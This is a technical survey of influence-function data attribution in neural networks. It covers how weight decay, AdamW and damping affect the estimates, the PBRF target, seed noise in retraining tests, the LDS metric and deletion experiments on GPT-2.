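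The Gauss-Newton scores are lower because this matrix omits part of the curvature. The omitted part is weighted by the residuals, so it is zero if they are all zero. Weight decay keeps residuals larger, so it can make the Gauss-Newton approximation worse while making the influence estimate less of an underestimate. Geertsema and Geertsema did not vary λ in their networks, so they could not measure either effect.

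### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Doubling the weights that feed into it leaves the predictions unchanged, so a penalty on their size does not constrain what the network can compute. According to *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), weight decay in such networks improves performance on new data mainly by raising the effective learning rate. Smaller weights have larger gradients, so each training step changes their direction more. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) describes the size of the weights as a balance between noisy gradients, which make them grow, and the penalty, which makes them shrink.

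Neither paper discusses influence, but the consequences for it follow from the scaling. If multiplying the weights by c does not change the loss, then at the rescaled weights the gradients are 1/c times as large and the Hessian is 1/c² times as large. Halving the weights therefore quadruples the curvature. If the Hessian is invertible, these factors cancel in the undamped influence formula, so the estimate stays the same. With damping, rescaling the weights by c has the same effect as changing δ to c²δ.

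Weight decay in these layers thus effectively reduces damping, even if λ itself is too small to change the Hessian noticeably. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* reports that in one network trained without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs as the weights grew. The effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the squared size of the weights, so a fixed δ would be ten times as strong relative to the curvature by the end of those epochs.

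Shrinking scale-invariant weights always reduces the penalty without changing the loss, so the penalised objective has no minimum at any non-zero weights. Its gradient along the weights is λ times their length, which is never zero. Training can reach a balance between growth and shrinkage of the weights, but that balance is not a stationary point of the objective. Weight decay therefore removes the minimum here, although it was needed to create one in the one-weight model. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which is one reason to doubt that findings from small networks without it will carry over to them.

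### Decoupled decay in AdamW

The optimiser also determines whether λI belongs in the Hessian. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, gives the same result whether the code adds an L2 penalty to the loss or shrinks the weights a little at each step, once the two constants are matched. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that this is not true of Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate s of its typical size. If g is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate, then, leaving out momentum, the two versions take these steps:

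Adam with an L2 penalty: −η(g + λθ)/s

AdamW: −ηg/s − ηλθ

In the first version, dividing by s also weakens the penalty for parameters with large gradients. AdamW decouples the shrinkage from this scaling by applying it without dividing by s. "Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" proves that no single L2 coefficient reproduces AdamW's steps when s differs between parameters.

If s stayed fixed, AdamW would minimise the loss plus (λ/2) Σ sᵢθᵢ². This penalty would add λsᵢ, rather than λ, to the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. With λ = 0.1, the entry for a parameter with a typical gradient size of sᵢ = 0.01 would increase by 0.001, and the entry for one with sᵢ = 0.0001 would increase by 0.00001. Adding 0.1 to both entries would regularise the matrix much more heavily than AdamW regularised the training. This is only a guide because, as Loshchilov and Hutter point out, s changes at every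 step.

Xie and Li (2024) report in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW uses the whole dataset at each step and converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss with every parameter kept between −1/λ and 1/λ. For λ = 0.01, these limits are −100 and 100. *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm* (2025) reports that training stays within the limits when the initial weights are small and λ has a typical value such as 0.01.

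If training converges inside them, the gradient of the unpenalised loss is zero and the matrix in the influence formula should contain no contribution from weight decay. Adding λI would then only damp the matrix and would not represent any penalty in the retrained models. This agrees with the fixed-s calculation, because the typical gradient size s also falls to zero at such a point when each step uses the whole dataset. Small random batches keep s above zero, so some weak, uneven regularisation probably remains.

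Convergence is a strong assumption, however, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Cautious Weight Decay* that nobody has established it for AdamW in this setting. They propose decaying a parameter only when the decay would move it in the same direction as the optimiser's update, and prove that several optimisers then converge to stationary points of the original loss. For a model trained to convergence this way, the correct Hessian would omit λI.

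An experiment with AdamW confirms that the choice of optimiser matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step by tracking how the omission changed later steps. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, a formula that assumed plain SGD had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with retraining, and one that modelled AdamW reached 0.84. The AdamW formula accounts for weight decay, momentum and the scaling by s, so the improvement could come from any of them.

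## Separating the sources of error and redefining the target (2022)

Basu and colleagues found low correlations between influence estimates and the results of retraining but could not isolate the cause. The network might not have finished training, damping might have distorted the estimate, the solver might have stopped too soon, or the linear approximation might have failed. Bae and colleagues separated these causes by moving from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time and measuring how far the network's outputs shifted at each step. They concluded that most of the disagreement comes from comparing the estimate with the wrong target.

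### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

In this table, θ⁰ is the original initialisation, θˢ is the set of parameters at which training stopped, and z is the deleted example:

| Procedure | What it minimises | Start | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | J(θ) − ℓ(z, θ)/n | θ⁰ | – |
| Warm-start retraining | The same | θˢ | Warm-start gap |
| Retraining with a proximity penalty | J(θ) − ℓ(z, θ)/n + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Proximity gap |
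| Proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) | The same, but with J(θ) replaced by a penalty on changed predictions | θˢ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | The same, with a linear network, a quadratic penalty and a linear loss on z | θˢ | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | An approximate solution of the row above | – | Solver error |

Bae and colleagues use "gap" for the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence differences because each is between the correct solutions to two different problems. They use "error" only for linearisation and the solver, where the estimate differs from the correct solution to the problem it is meant to solve. The sum of the five distances is an upper limit on the total distance, which can be smaller because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

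The warm-start gap arises because many parameter settings can fit the same data. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest its starting point. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and two training examples, one requiring a + b = 2 and the other a = 2. Training from (0, 0) ends at (2, 0). Without the second example, every point with a + b = 2 is a minimum. Retraining from (2, 0), a warm start, leaves the parameters unchanged, while retraining from (0, 0), a cold start, ends at (1, 1). Deleting the example therefore changes a by 0 or −1, depending on the starting point. The influence estimate is 0, because the trained model fits the deleted example perfectly and its gradient is zero. This matches the warm-start result but not the result of training without the example from the beginning.

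The proximity gap comes from damping, which, as noted earlier, makes the formula estimate retraining with a penalty for leaving the trained parameters. To see why, take a fully trained model θ̂, reduce the weight of z by ε, and add the penalty (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². At the new minimum,

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) + δ(θ(ε) − θ̂) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives

(H + δI) dθ/dε = ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

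The solution to the penalised problem is the damped influence formula. The penalty has zero gradient at θ̂, so it does not move the trained parameters, but it adds curvature δ in every direction. On a quadratic loss, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, so Bae and colleagues compare the penalised version to a short warm-start run.

Damping also explains why Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradient. Bae and colleagues found that the software used a different damping strength for each solver, so the two solvers were estimating different quantities.

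### Building the PBRF

If training stops early, warm-start retraining changes the model largely because the model trains for longer. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier of points in a plane. Retraining without one point in the corner moved the whole boundary between the classes to fit the other points better, while the influence estimate changed the boundary only locally. They consider the effect of longer training a nuisance, and call influence functions "arguably more useful" than retraining insofar as they exclude it.

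To remove the nuisance, they replace the training objective with one that θˢ already minimises. For a full deletion, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where f(x, θ) is the network's output for input x. The function D is a Bregman divergence. For a new output u and an old output v, it is

Dᵢ(u, v) = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(v) − ∇ℓᵢ(v)ᵀ(u − v)

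The divergence D is the height of the loss at u above its tangent at v. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so D is never negative. For the squared error ½(u − y)², D is ½(u − v)², which does not depend on the label y. The divergence term therefore penalises every change in the training predictions, even an improvement. If the label is 10, the old prediction 8 and the new prediction 9, the training loss falls from 2 to 0.5, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.5. For squared error and cross-entropy, the divergence term is equivalent to training on labels taken from the model's own predictions.

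Minimising the second term of the objective, −ℓ(z, θ)/n, raises the model's loss on the deleted example, and the third term is the proximity penalty. Without a deletion, only the divergence and the proximity penalty remain. Both are zero at θˢ and neither can be negative, so θˢ is the minimum even if training was unfinished.

The PBRF also gives a reason to use the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The Hessian term containing the network's second derivatives is multiplied by the objective's gradient with respect to the outputs. The divergence's gradient is zero at θˢ, so that term vanishes, leaving exactly the Gauss-Newton Hessian plus δI. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, whereas others had treated it as an approximation to ordinary influence.

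The five numbers from earlier (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10) show all the steps at once. Suppose training starts at 0 and stops at θˢ = 2, before reaching the mean of 4. With δ = 1, deleting the value 10 gives these results:

| Procedure | Final θ | Change from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, from a cold or warm start | 2.50 | +0.50 |
| Retraining with a proximity penalty | 2.22 | +0.22 |
| PBRF | 1.11 | −0.89 |
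| Influence estimate | 1.20 | −0.80 |

Retraining raises θ even though the deleted value was the largest, because θ was still rising. Training longer on all five numbers would have raised θ to 4, so the deletion itself accounts for a change of −1.5. The estimate and the PBRF both have the right sign, but damping makes both too small in magnitude.

### Results from twenty deletions per model

For each model, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and ran every procedure for each deletion. The cold-start runs repeated the original initialisation and batch order, then continued for half as many epochs again. The other runs started from θˢ and lasted half as long as the original training. They computed the influence estimates using LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

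For logistic regression trained to convergence with λ = 0.01, all five distances rounded to zero, and the estimated changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with those from retraining. For a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, the correlation was only 0.03 with retraining but 0.97 with the PBRF.

They found the same contrast in five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. These are the correlations between the influence estimates and each target:

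| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, cold start | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

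With 20 deletions, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only five of the 20 retraining coefficients meet this threshold, and two of those are negative. Deleting examples at random is also a harder test than deleting the most influential images, as Basu and colleagues did. In their study, influence estimates for LeNet with weight decay had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with warm-start retraining on MNIST, compared with 0.32 here.

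Agreement with the PBRF is much stronger but varies between networks. LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8, and its much higher Pearson correlation suggests that a few large effects dominate. ResNet-20, the most modern architecture in the table, has the lowest Pearson correlation with the PBRF.

To compare the five components, Bae and colleagues measured the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data:

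| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

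The three gaps are usually far larger than the linearisation and solver errors. The transformer has the largest non-convergence gap, probably because training stopped after ten epochs to avoid overfitting. Both errors are also by far the largest for the transformer.

These distances may understate the importance of the errors. Deleting one example barely moves a network's outputs, and the PBRF penalises any movement, so the PBRF and its linearised version both stay near the original model. The distance between them would be small even if one moved twice as far as the other. The gaps, however, include the effect of 50% more training, much of which would appear even if nothing were deleted. The correlations are better evidence that influence estimates track the PBRF, but Bae and colleagues report them only for small datasets, not for CIFAR-10 or the transformer.

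They also tested the role of unfinished training without using the PBRF. They continued training twice from θˢ, once with the full dataset and once without the deleted example, and added the difference in parameters to θˢ. For perceptrons on four datasets, this raised the Pearson correlation with influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Shifting every measured change in loss by the same amount would not have changed the correlation, so the effect of the extra training must have differed between examples. The improvement supports their diagnosis because both runs use the original training loss. The PBRF's correlation was still higher on every dataset, at 0.85–0.98.

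### What weight decay and damping each change

Bae and colleagues then varied one setting at a time for a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on a tenth of MNIST. They tried ten values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.5, and twelve values of δ from 0.000001 to 0.5:

| Component | More weight decay (λ) | More damping (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Falls | No effect |
| Proximity gap | Falls | Rises |
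| Non-convergence gap | Falls | Not discussed |
| Linearisation error | Falls | Falls |
| Solver error | Falls | Falls |

The warm-start gap cannot depend on damping, since neither kind of retraining uses it.

Bae and colleagues say weight decay has its effect because it makes the training objective behave more like a strictly convex one, and they note that this agrees with Basu and colleagues. The two papers agree only on the direction of the effect. Strong weight decay also shrinks a network's outputs, so the distances between them can fall without any gain in relative accuracy. In Basu and colleagues' small digit network, the correlations began to fall once λ exceeded 0.01, and output distances alone might not reveal this decline.

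Damping makes the linear system easier to solve and keeps the parameters close to θˢ, where the linear approximation is better. But it does so by moving the target closer to the estimate. The five numbers show how far this can go, again with training stopped at 2:

| δ | PBRF | Influence estimate | Estimate as a share of the PBRF | Estimate as a share of the deletion's effect (−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
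| 0 | −2.00 | −1.60 | 80% | 107% |
| 1 | −0.89 | −0.80 | 90% | 53% |
| 9 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 98% | 11% |

As the damping strength δ grows, the estimate matches the PBRF more closely but captures less of the deletion's effect. When δ is very large, both the estimate and the PBRF reduce to the dot product of the training and test gradients divided by nδ, so the curvature no longer matters. A high correlation with the PBRF is therefore hard to interpret without knowing δ.

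The results for width and depth differ from those of the 2020 study, in which Basu and colleagues found lower correlations in wider and deeper networks on Iris. Bae and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 8,192 units and found that the linearisation error fell as width increased, as expected if wide networks behave almost linearly. They found no strong relationship between depth and any component of the error in networks with 1 to 15 layers.

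The two studies measured different things, so both findings on width can be right. A wide network may be close to linear, which helps the estimate match the PBRF. The same network may also fit each label almost independently of the others, which makes a damped estimate fall short of retraining. The disagreement about depth is harder to resolve because the studies used different datasets and different measures of accuracy.

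Increasing training from 100 to 9,000 epochs reduced the non-convergence gap. Deleting larger groups of examples widened the warm-start gap and sharply increased the linearisation error.

### Is the PBRF worth estimating?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks give "accurate answers to a different question" and are not necessarily fragile. They argue that a well-defined target lets researchers test a solver directly, without strong weight decay or training to convergence just to make the retraining comparison work. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) use the PBRF as that target. They delete groups of training examples from a logistic regression, a perceptron and a small ResNet, and score estimates against the PBRF. The usual estimate for a group ignores the curvature of the deleted examples' own losses. Choi and colleagues divide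 each group into clusters and use an approximation of that curvature to reweight the clusters' contributions. This matches the PBRF better in their experiments, but the improvement may or may not carry over to retraining.

Bae and colleagues also argue that many applications do not depend on an exact match with retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a tenth of MNIST, then ranked the images by self-influence. The top 20% by PBRF score contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions did about as well. But they compared these methods only with inspecting images in random order. In the earlier tests by Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, gradients alone found mislabelled examples almost as well as LiSSA on one network, so success at this task is weak evidence that the PBRF is the right target.

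The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* objects that the PBRF does not show what would have happened if an example had been left out of training, although others often advertise influence functions as doing this. It also reports finding almost no outside evidence that influence scores predict the behaviour of neural networks, apart from plausible-looking results and the detection of mislabelled data. The post later added one success, a correct prediction that language models trained on "A is B" do not generalise to "B is A". In a reply, one reader pointed out that learning an example and then unlearning it differs from never having learned it.

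The PBRF formula makes this last objection precise. The deleted example z appears twice, once in the divergence and once in −ℓ(z, θ)/n. Adding the two terms cancels the loss at the new output and leaves only a constant push away from the label, as strong as the loss's slope at the model's output under θˢ. If the model fits z perfectly, that slope is zero and the PBRF stays exactly at θˢ. Deleting a perfectly memorised example therefore has no effect under the PBRF, even if a model that had never seen the example would get it wrong. Influence estimates also assign the deletion no effect, so comparing them with the PBRF cannot reveal the problem.

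Other targets also allow for unfinished training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* proposes continuing to train from θˢ with and without the example, taking the difference, and averaging over random batch orders. On tabular, image and text data, the accuracy of influence methods against this target stayed stable as the extra training grew longer, but it never reached the peak accuracy of simpler methods that use only gradients. An estimate that is close to the PBRF may therefore not be the most accurate one available under another reasonable definition of influence.

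The same paper derives a correction for unfinished training that accounts for how the example's gradient would change as training continued. In the five-number example, the gradient for the value 10 is −8 at θ = 2 but would be −6 at θ = 4. Without damping, the correction changes the estimate from −1.6 to −1.2, which is also the estimate for the fully trained model. The PBRF does not include this correction because it keeps the other predictions near their current values.

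Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues object on mathematical grounds that Bae and colleagues' argument relies "crucially on the convexity assumption". The published derivation does assume that the objective is strongly convex in the parameters when ε = 0, but the PBRF itself needs a weaker assumption. If the loss is convex in the network's outputs and δ is positive, θˢ is the only minimum before the deletion, and the curvature there is positive in every direction. For a smooth network, this guarantees a nearby minimum after a small enough change in the example's weight, even if the loss is not convex in the parameters. Deleting the example entirely may be too large a change for this guarantee to hold.

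Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues handle unfinished training differently, by keeping the original objective and looking for nearby parameters where the leftover gradient is the same after reweighting as before. For linear models without damping, this condition is identical to the PBRF's. In the five-number example, both give a change of −2. For neural networks, the conditions differ because theirs uses the full Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

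## Doubts about the retraining test (2021 to 2026)

Bae and colleagues responded to the low correlations by proposing a different target, the PBRF. Other researchers kept retraining as the target and asked how well one or two runs per deletion can measure the deletion's effect. If the measured changes are mostly noise, even perfect influence estimates will correlate poorly with them.

### Scores that change with the random seed

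K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, compared retraining with itself. They trained a small convolutional network, with weight decay, on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s, and measured each training image's influence on 200 test images. They then repeated the whole procedure with a different random initialisation, data order or batch size. If influence is a stable property of the data, the two sets of scores should agree. These are the average Spearman correlations between them:

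| What changed | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence functions | Gradient dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.664 |
| Data order | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.774 |
| Batch size | 0.116 | 0.010 | 0.704 |

When the initialisation changed, the retraining results had a Pearson correlation of only 0.043 with each other. By a standard formula, even a perfect estimate of each image's average effect would then have a correlation of only about 0.21 (the square root of 0.043) with the results from a single seed.

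That limit does not strictly apply to an influence estimate, which uses the gradients and Hessian of one model. An image may affect one trained network and not another, and an estimate could in principle capture that difference. The low agreement in the table reflects both real differences of this kind and noise.

Damping makes the middle column harder to interpret. K and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian and found that small changes in the damping term δ altered the influence scores a lot. More damping would have made the scores more reproducible, but not necessarily more accurate, because heavy damping turns the estimate into the gradient dot product in the last column.

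K and Søgaard next averaged the scores over 20 models and compared the averages from two separate sets of 20. Averaging raised the Pearson correlation for retraining from 0.238 to 0.595, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.050 to 0.130, which suggests that only a few large effects were reproducible. Averaging did not help influence functions, possibly because a nearly singular Hessian gives some models enormous scores that dominate the average.

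They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard for deep networks, and propose instead to test whether a method can find deliberately poisoned training examples. A method could pass this test of usefulness without predicting the result of deleting any training example.

Some influence scores are more stable. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) examines self-influence, an example's estimated influence on its own loss, in two language models. Changing the initialisation, data order and batch size together altered these scores much less than K and Søgaard's results would suggest. Self-influence probably depends largely on how hard an example is to fit, which is likely to be similar across models.

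Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of deleting each training image could be distinguished from training noise. They used datasets of only 150 handwritten digits and 500 colour photographs so that they could examine every pair of training and test images. For a two-layer convolutional network, the average p-value for the effect of a deletion was 0.331 on digits and 0.692 on photographs when the initialisation varied. When only the batch order varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487, so initialisation was the larger source of noise.

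The exact p-values deserve little weight. If no deletion had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so the observed average of 0.692 suggests that this test overstates the noise. A likely cause is that it compares every full-data model with every reduced-data model, including pairs that started from different initialisations.

Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the estimation methods they tried, including influence functions, gave average scores that correlated with the average effects of retraining. The influence scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example, a much more local change than retraining from scratch.

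A few pairs of images had consistent effects across runs, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating methods only on such pairs. This would make the test more reliable, but it would also favour unusually large effects. A good score would therefore be weak evidence of how well a method works on ordinary examples.

### The Iris experiment, repeated 50 times

Basu and colleagues had found that influence estimates on the Iris flower dataset became less accurate in wider and deeper networks, and more accurate with weight decay. Epifano and colleagues trained each Iris network 50 times to see whether these findings were robust. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: weight decay, stochastic weight averaging (which averages the parameters from several points in training) and Bayesian neural networks (which learn a probability distribution for each weight).

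They found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation between estimates and retraining (p > 0.5 in every case). The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian increased with width and depth, as in the original study, but the estimates did not become less accurate as it increased.

They report that estimates were more accurate for regularised models and most accurate for Bayesian ones, and that weight averaging helped only without weight decay. But their analysis of variance showed no significant difference between any of the model types (p > 0.05), so the experiment suggests that regularisation improves accuracy but does not establish it.

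Epifano and colleagues changed the design, which may explain part of their disagreement with Basu and colleagues. They set the damping term δ to 0.01, ten times the value used for the original network without weight decay. If weak damping caused some of the original gap, the larger value would have narrowed it.

They also computed influence for the last layer alone, and on Iris they retrained only that layer after each deletion. With the other layers frozen, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression on fixed features, so its loss is convex regardless of the network's depth. Finding no effect of depth in this setting is therefore weak evidence about estimates that use every layer.

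The apparent advantage of Bayesian networks did not carry over to larger models. Epifano and colleagues used regularisation to train a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on handwritten digits and colour photographs, and repeated each experiment ten times. Only the small network trained on digits had a significant correlation.

They suspect the test more than the estimates, and criticise both of its main parts. Their argument against Spearman correlation uses two networks that both score about 0.85. The estimates follow the true changes closely apart from their scale in one network, but deviate a lot in the other. This is a fair warning against relying on one number, although a correlation of 0.85 still means that most of the ranking is right. They also report the absolute value of the correlation, which would give a reversed ranking the same score as a correct one.

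They object to warm-start retraining because the model may not stay near its original minimum. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on handwritten digits it jumped sharply. They interpret the jump as a sign that the model left the minimum where the influence formula applies. Noise from small batches could cause similar jumps, so the loss curve alone does not prove this.

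Epifano and colleagues also point out that deleting one example changes its weight by 1/n, which is about 0.007 for Iris but only 0.000017 for 60,000 digits. They suggest that a first-order formula may lack the resolution for such small changes, but a linear approximation gets more accurate as the change gets smaller. Small changes make the effect harder to measure, because it shrinks while the noise from retraining does not.

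### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose that deleting an example raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the full-data and reduced-data models use different seeds, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. Averaging N such differences gives a standard error of 0.014/√N. For the effect to be twice its standard error, N must be about 800, which takes 1,600 training runs for one example.

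Sharing seeds reduces the cost. If both models start from the same initialisation and see the same batches, much of the random variation affects both and cancels in the difference. With a correlation of ρ between the two losses, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(2(1 − ρ)), and the number of pairs needed is about 800(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between paired runs | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs needed |
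|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 0.0014 | 8 |

Even with these numbers, a real effect would pass the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, and ranking examples with similar effects would take even more runs. The saving also depends on how carefully the runs are matched. If deleting an example shifts every later example forward by one place, all the remaining batches change and the two runs may soon diverge.

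None of the early experiments on deep networks came close to hundreds of retraining runs per deletion, so their low correlations do not show how accurate the influence estimates were.

### Deletion as a shift in a distribution

Training is random, so each run on a dataset draws one model from a distribution of possible models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose that an estimate should predict how deleting an example changes this distribution, even if it cannot predict the outcome of any single run.

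They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", and support this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The predicted and actual outputs after different deletions had a correlation close to zero on individual runs. When they compared outputs averaged over seeds, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds. This did not depend on matching the runs, because the full-data and reduced-data models used independent seeds.

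This is strong evidence that the test alone can produce near-zero correlations. The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step, so the result is not direct evidence for influence functions.

A distribution can also change in ways that leave its average alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare three measures of influence:

- Mean influence is the change in the average output.
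- Variance influence is the change in how much the output varies between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is, roughly, how far the outputs in one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

In a simple regression with one input, deleting one point changed the average prediction most. Deleting its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the prediction much more uncertain. Ordinary influence would rank the neighbour as less important.

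The three measures also rank groups of examples differently. For the concrete network, 47% of the random subsets in the top 10% by mean influence were also in the top 10% by Wasserstein influence, but only 8% were in the top 10% by variance influence. The overlap expected by chance is about 10%. On handwritten digits, the overlaps were 54% and 11%.

When retraining outcomes are random, "most influential" may not have a single meaning. *f-INE* (2025) describes a case where deleting one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point with a probability of 0.1, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once and wants a dependable improvement should delete the first, but someone who will train 20 models and keep the best should delete the second, because the chance of at least one large gain is 88%.

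### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) relies on larger effects, because each retrained model omits many examples at once. Researchers draw equal-sized random subsets of the training data and retrain a model on each, often with several seeds. They then compute the rank correlation between the models' outputs and each subset's summed influence scores, and usually average it over many test examples.

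For instance, suppose a method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, scores of 4, 3, 2 and −1 for their effect on a model's output. With subsets of two, the results might be:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 4 |
| A, C | 6 | 6 |
| B, C | 5 | 5 |
| A, D | 3 | 3 |
| B, D | 2 | 2 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 |

The sums put the subsets in the right order except for {A, B}, which ranks first by score but third by output, perhaps because A and B are near-duplicates. The LDS is 0.83.

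Random subsets help with noise because many small effects add up. Suppose the individual effects of 10,000 training examples have a standard deviation of 0.001. The total effect then varies by about 0.05 between random halves of the data, which is five times the seed noise of 0.01 in the earlier calculation. The effect of a single deletion was only a tenth of that noise.

However, the LDS does not detect several kinds of error, including errors of scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the magnitude of estimates based on approximate Hessians is often wrong by a large factor.

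The LDS can also miss errors of sign. If every score in the example were 5 lower, all four training examples would appear harmful. Each sum would fall by 10, so the order would stay the same and the LDS would still be 0.83. A high LDS therefore shows that a method can tell more helpful examples from less helpful ones, but not that it can identify which examples are harmful.

Because the score compares average outputs, it measures only mean influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose replacing the change in the average with the Wasserstein distance, which is also sensitive to errors in scale and spread. They tested several methods on 20 subsets, each omitting 10% of the data, with 50 seeds per subset. Only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance.

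The test result also depends on the choice of subsets. A score based on random halves of the training data is weak evidence of how well a method predicts the effect of removing one example or a group of similar examples, because random subsets rarely contain all of one group and none of another.

### Single deletions in GPT-2, averaged over 50 seeds

Li and colleagues returned to single deletions with enough runs to reduce the noise. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 text sequences. Before computing any scores, they chose 50 of the sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs.

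Li and colleagues matched the runs closely. Within a seed, every model had the same initialisation and the same batches, except that a batch with a missing sequence had seven sequences instead of eight. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and used deterministic computation.

They then averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the 50 seeds. Across 487 test passages, LoRIF, their method for storing gradients in compressed form, had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.397 with retraining. LoGRA, an earlier method that projects gradients into fewer dimensions, had 0.365.

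This is clear evidence that influence estimates contain information about the effects of single deletions in a language model, even when the deleted examples are not chosen for being the most influential. A correlation of 0.4 is still modest, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the estimates and how much from noise in the measured effects. Comparing the measured effects from one half of the seeds with those from the other half would show how much noise remains. The 95% confidence intervals, about ±0.012, account for the choice of test passages but not for the choice of the 50 deleted sequences.

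Li and colleagues also deleted groups from a much larger training set of 232,585 sequences, which tests the signs that the LDS can miss. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on ten test passages with three seeds each. These are the changes after deleting the sequences with the highest or lowest LoRIF scores for each passage:

| Sequences deleted | Highest scores deleted | Lowest scores deleted |
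|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Deleting the supposedly helpful sequences made predictions worse, and deleting the supposedly harmful ones made them better. Models with less data also trained for fewer steps, which probably explains part of the increase in the middle column but is unlikely to explain the improvements in the last column.

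### When the members of a group interact

Leave-one-out retraining has another weakness, which more seeds cannot fix. It can correctly measure the effect of deleting each point alone and still miss a large effect of deleting several together. K and Søgaard illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary depends on two neighbouring points of the same class. Deleting either one barely moves the boundary, because the other holds it in place, but deleting both moves it a long way.

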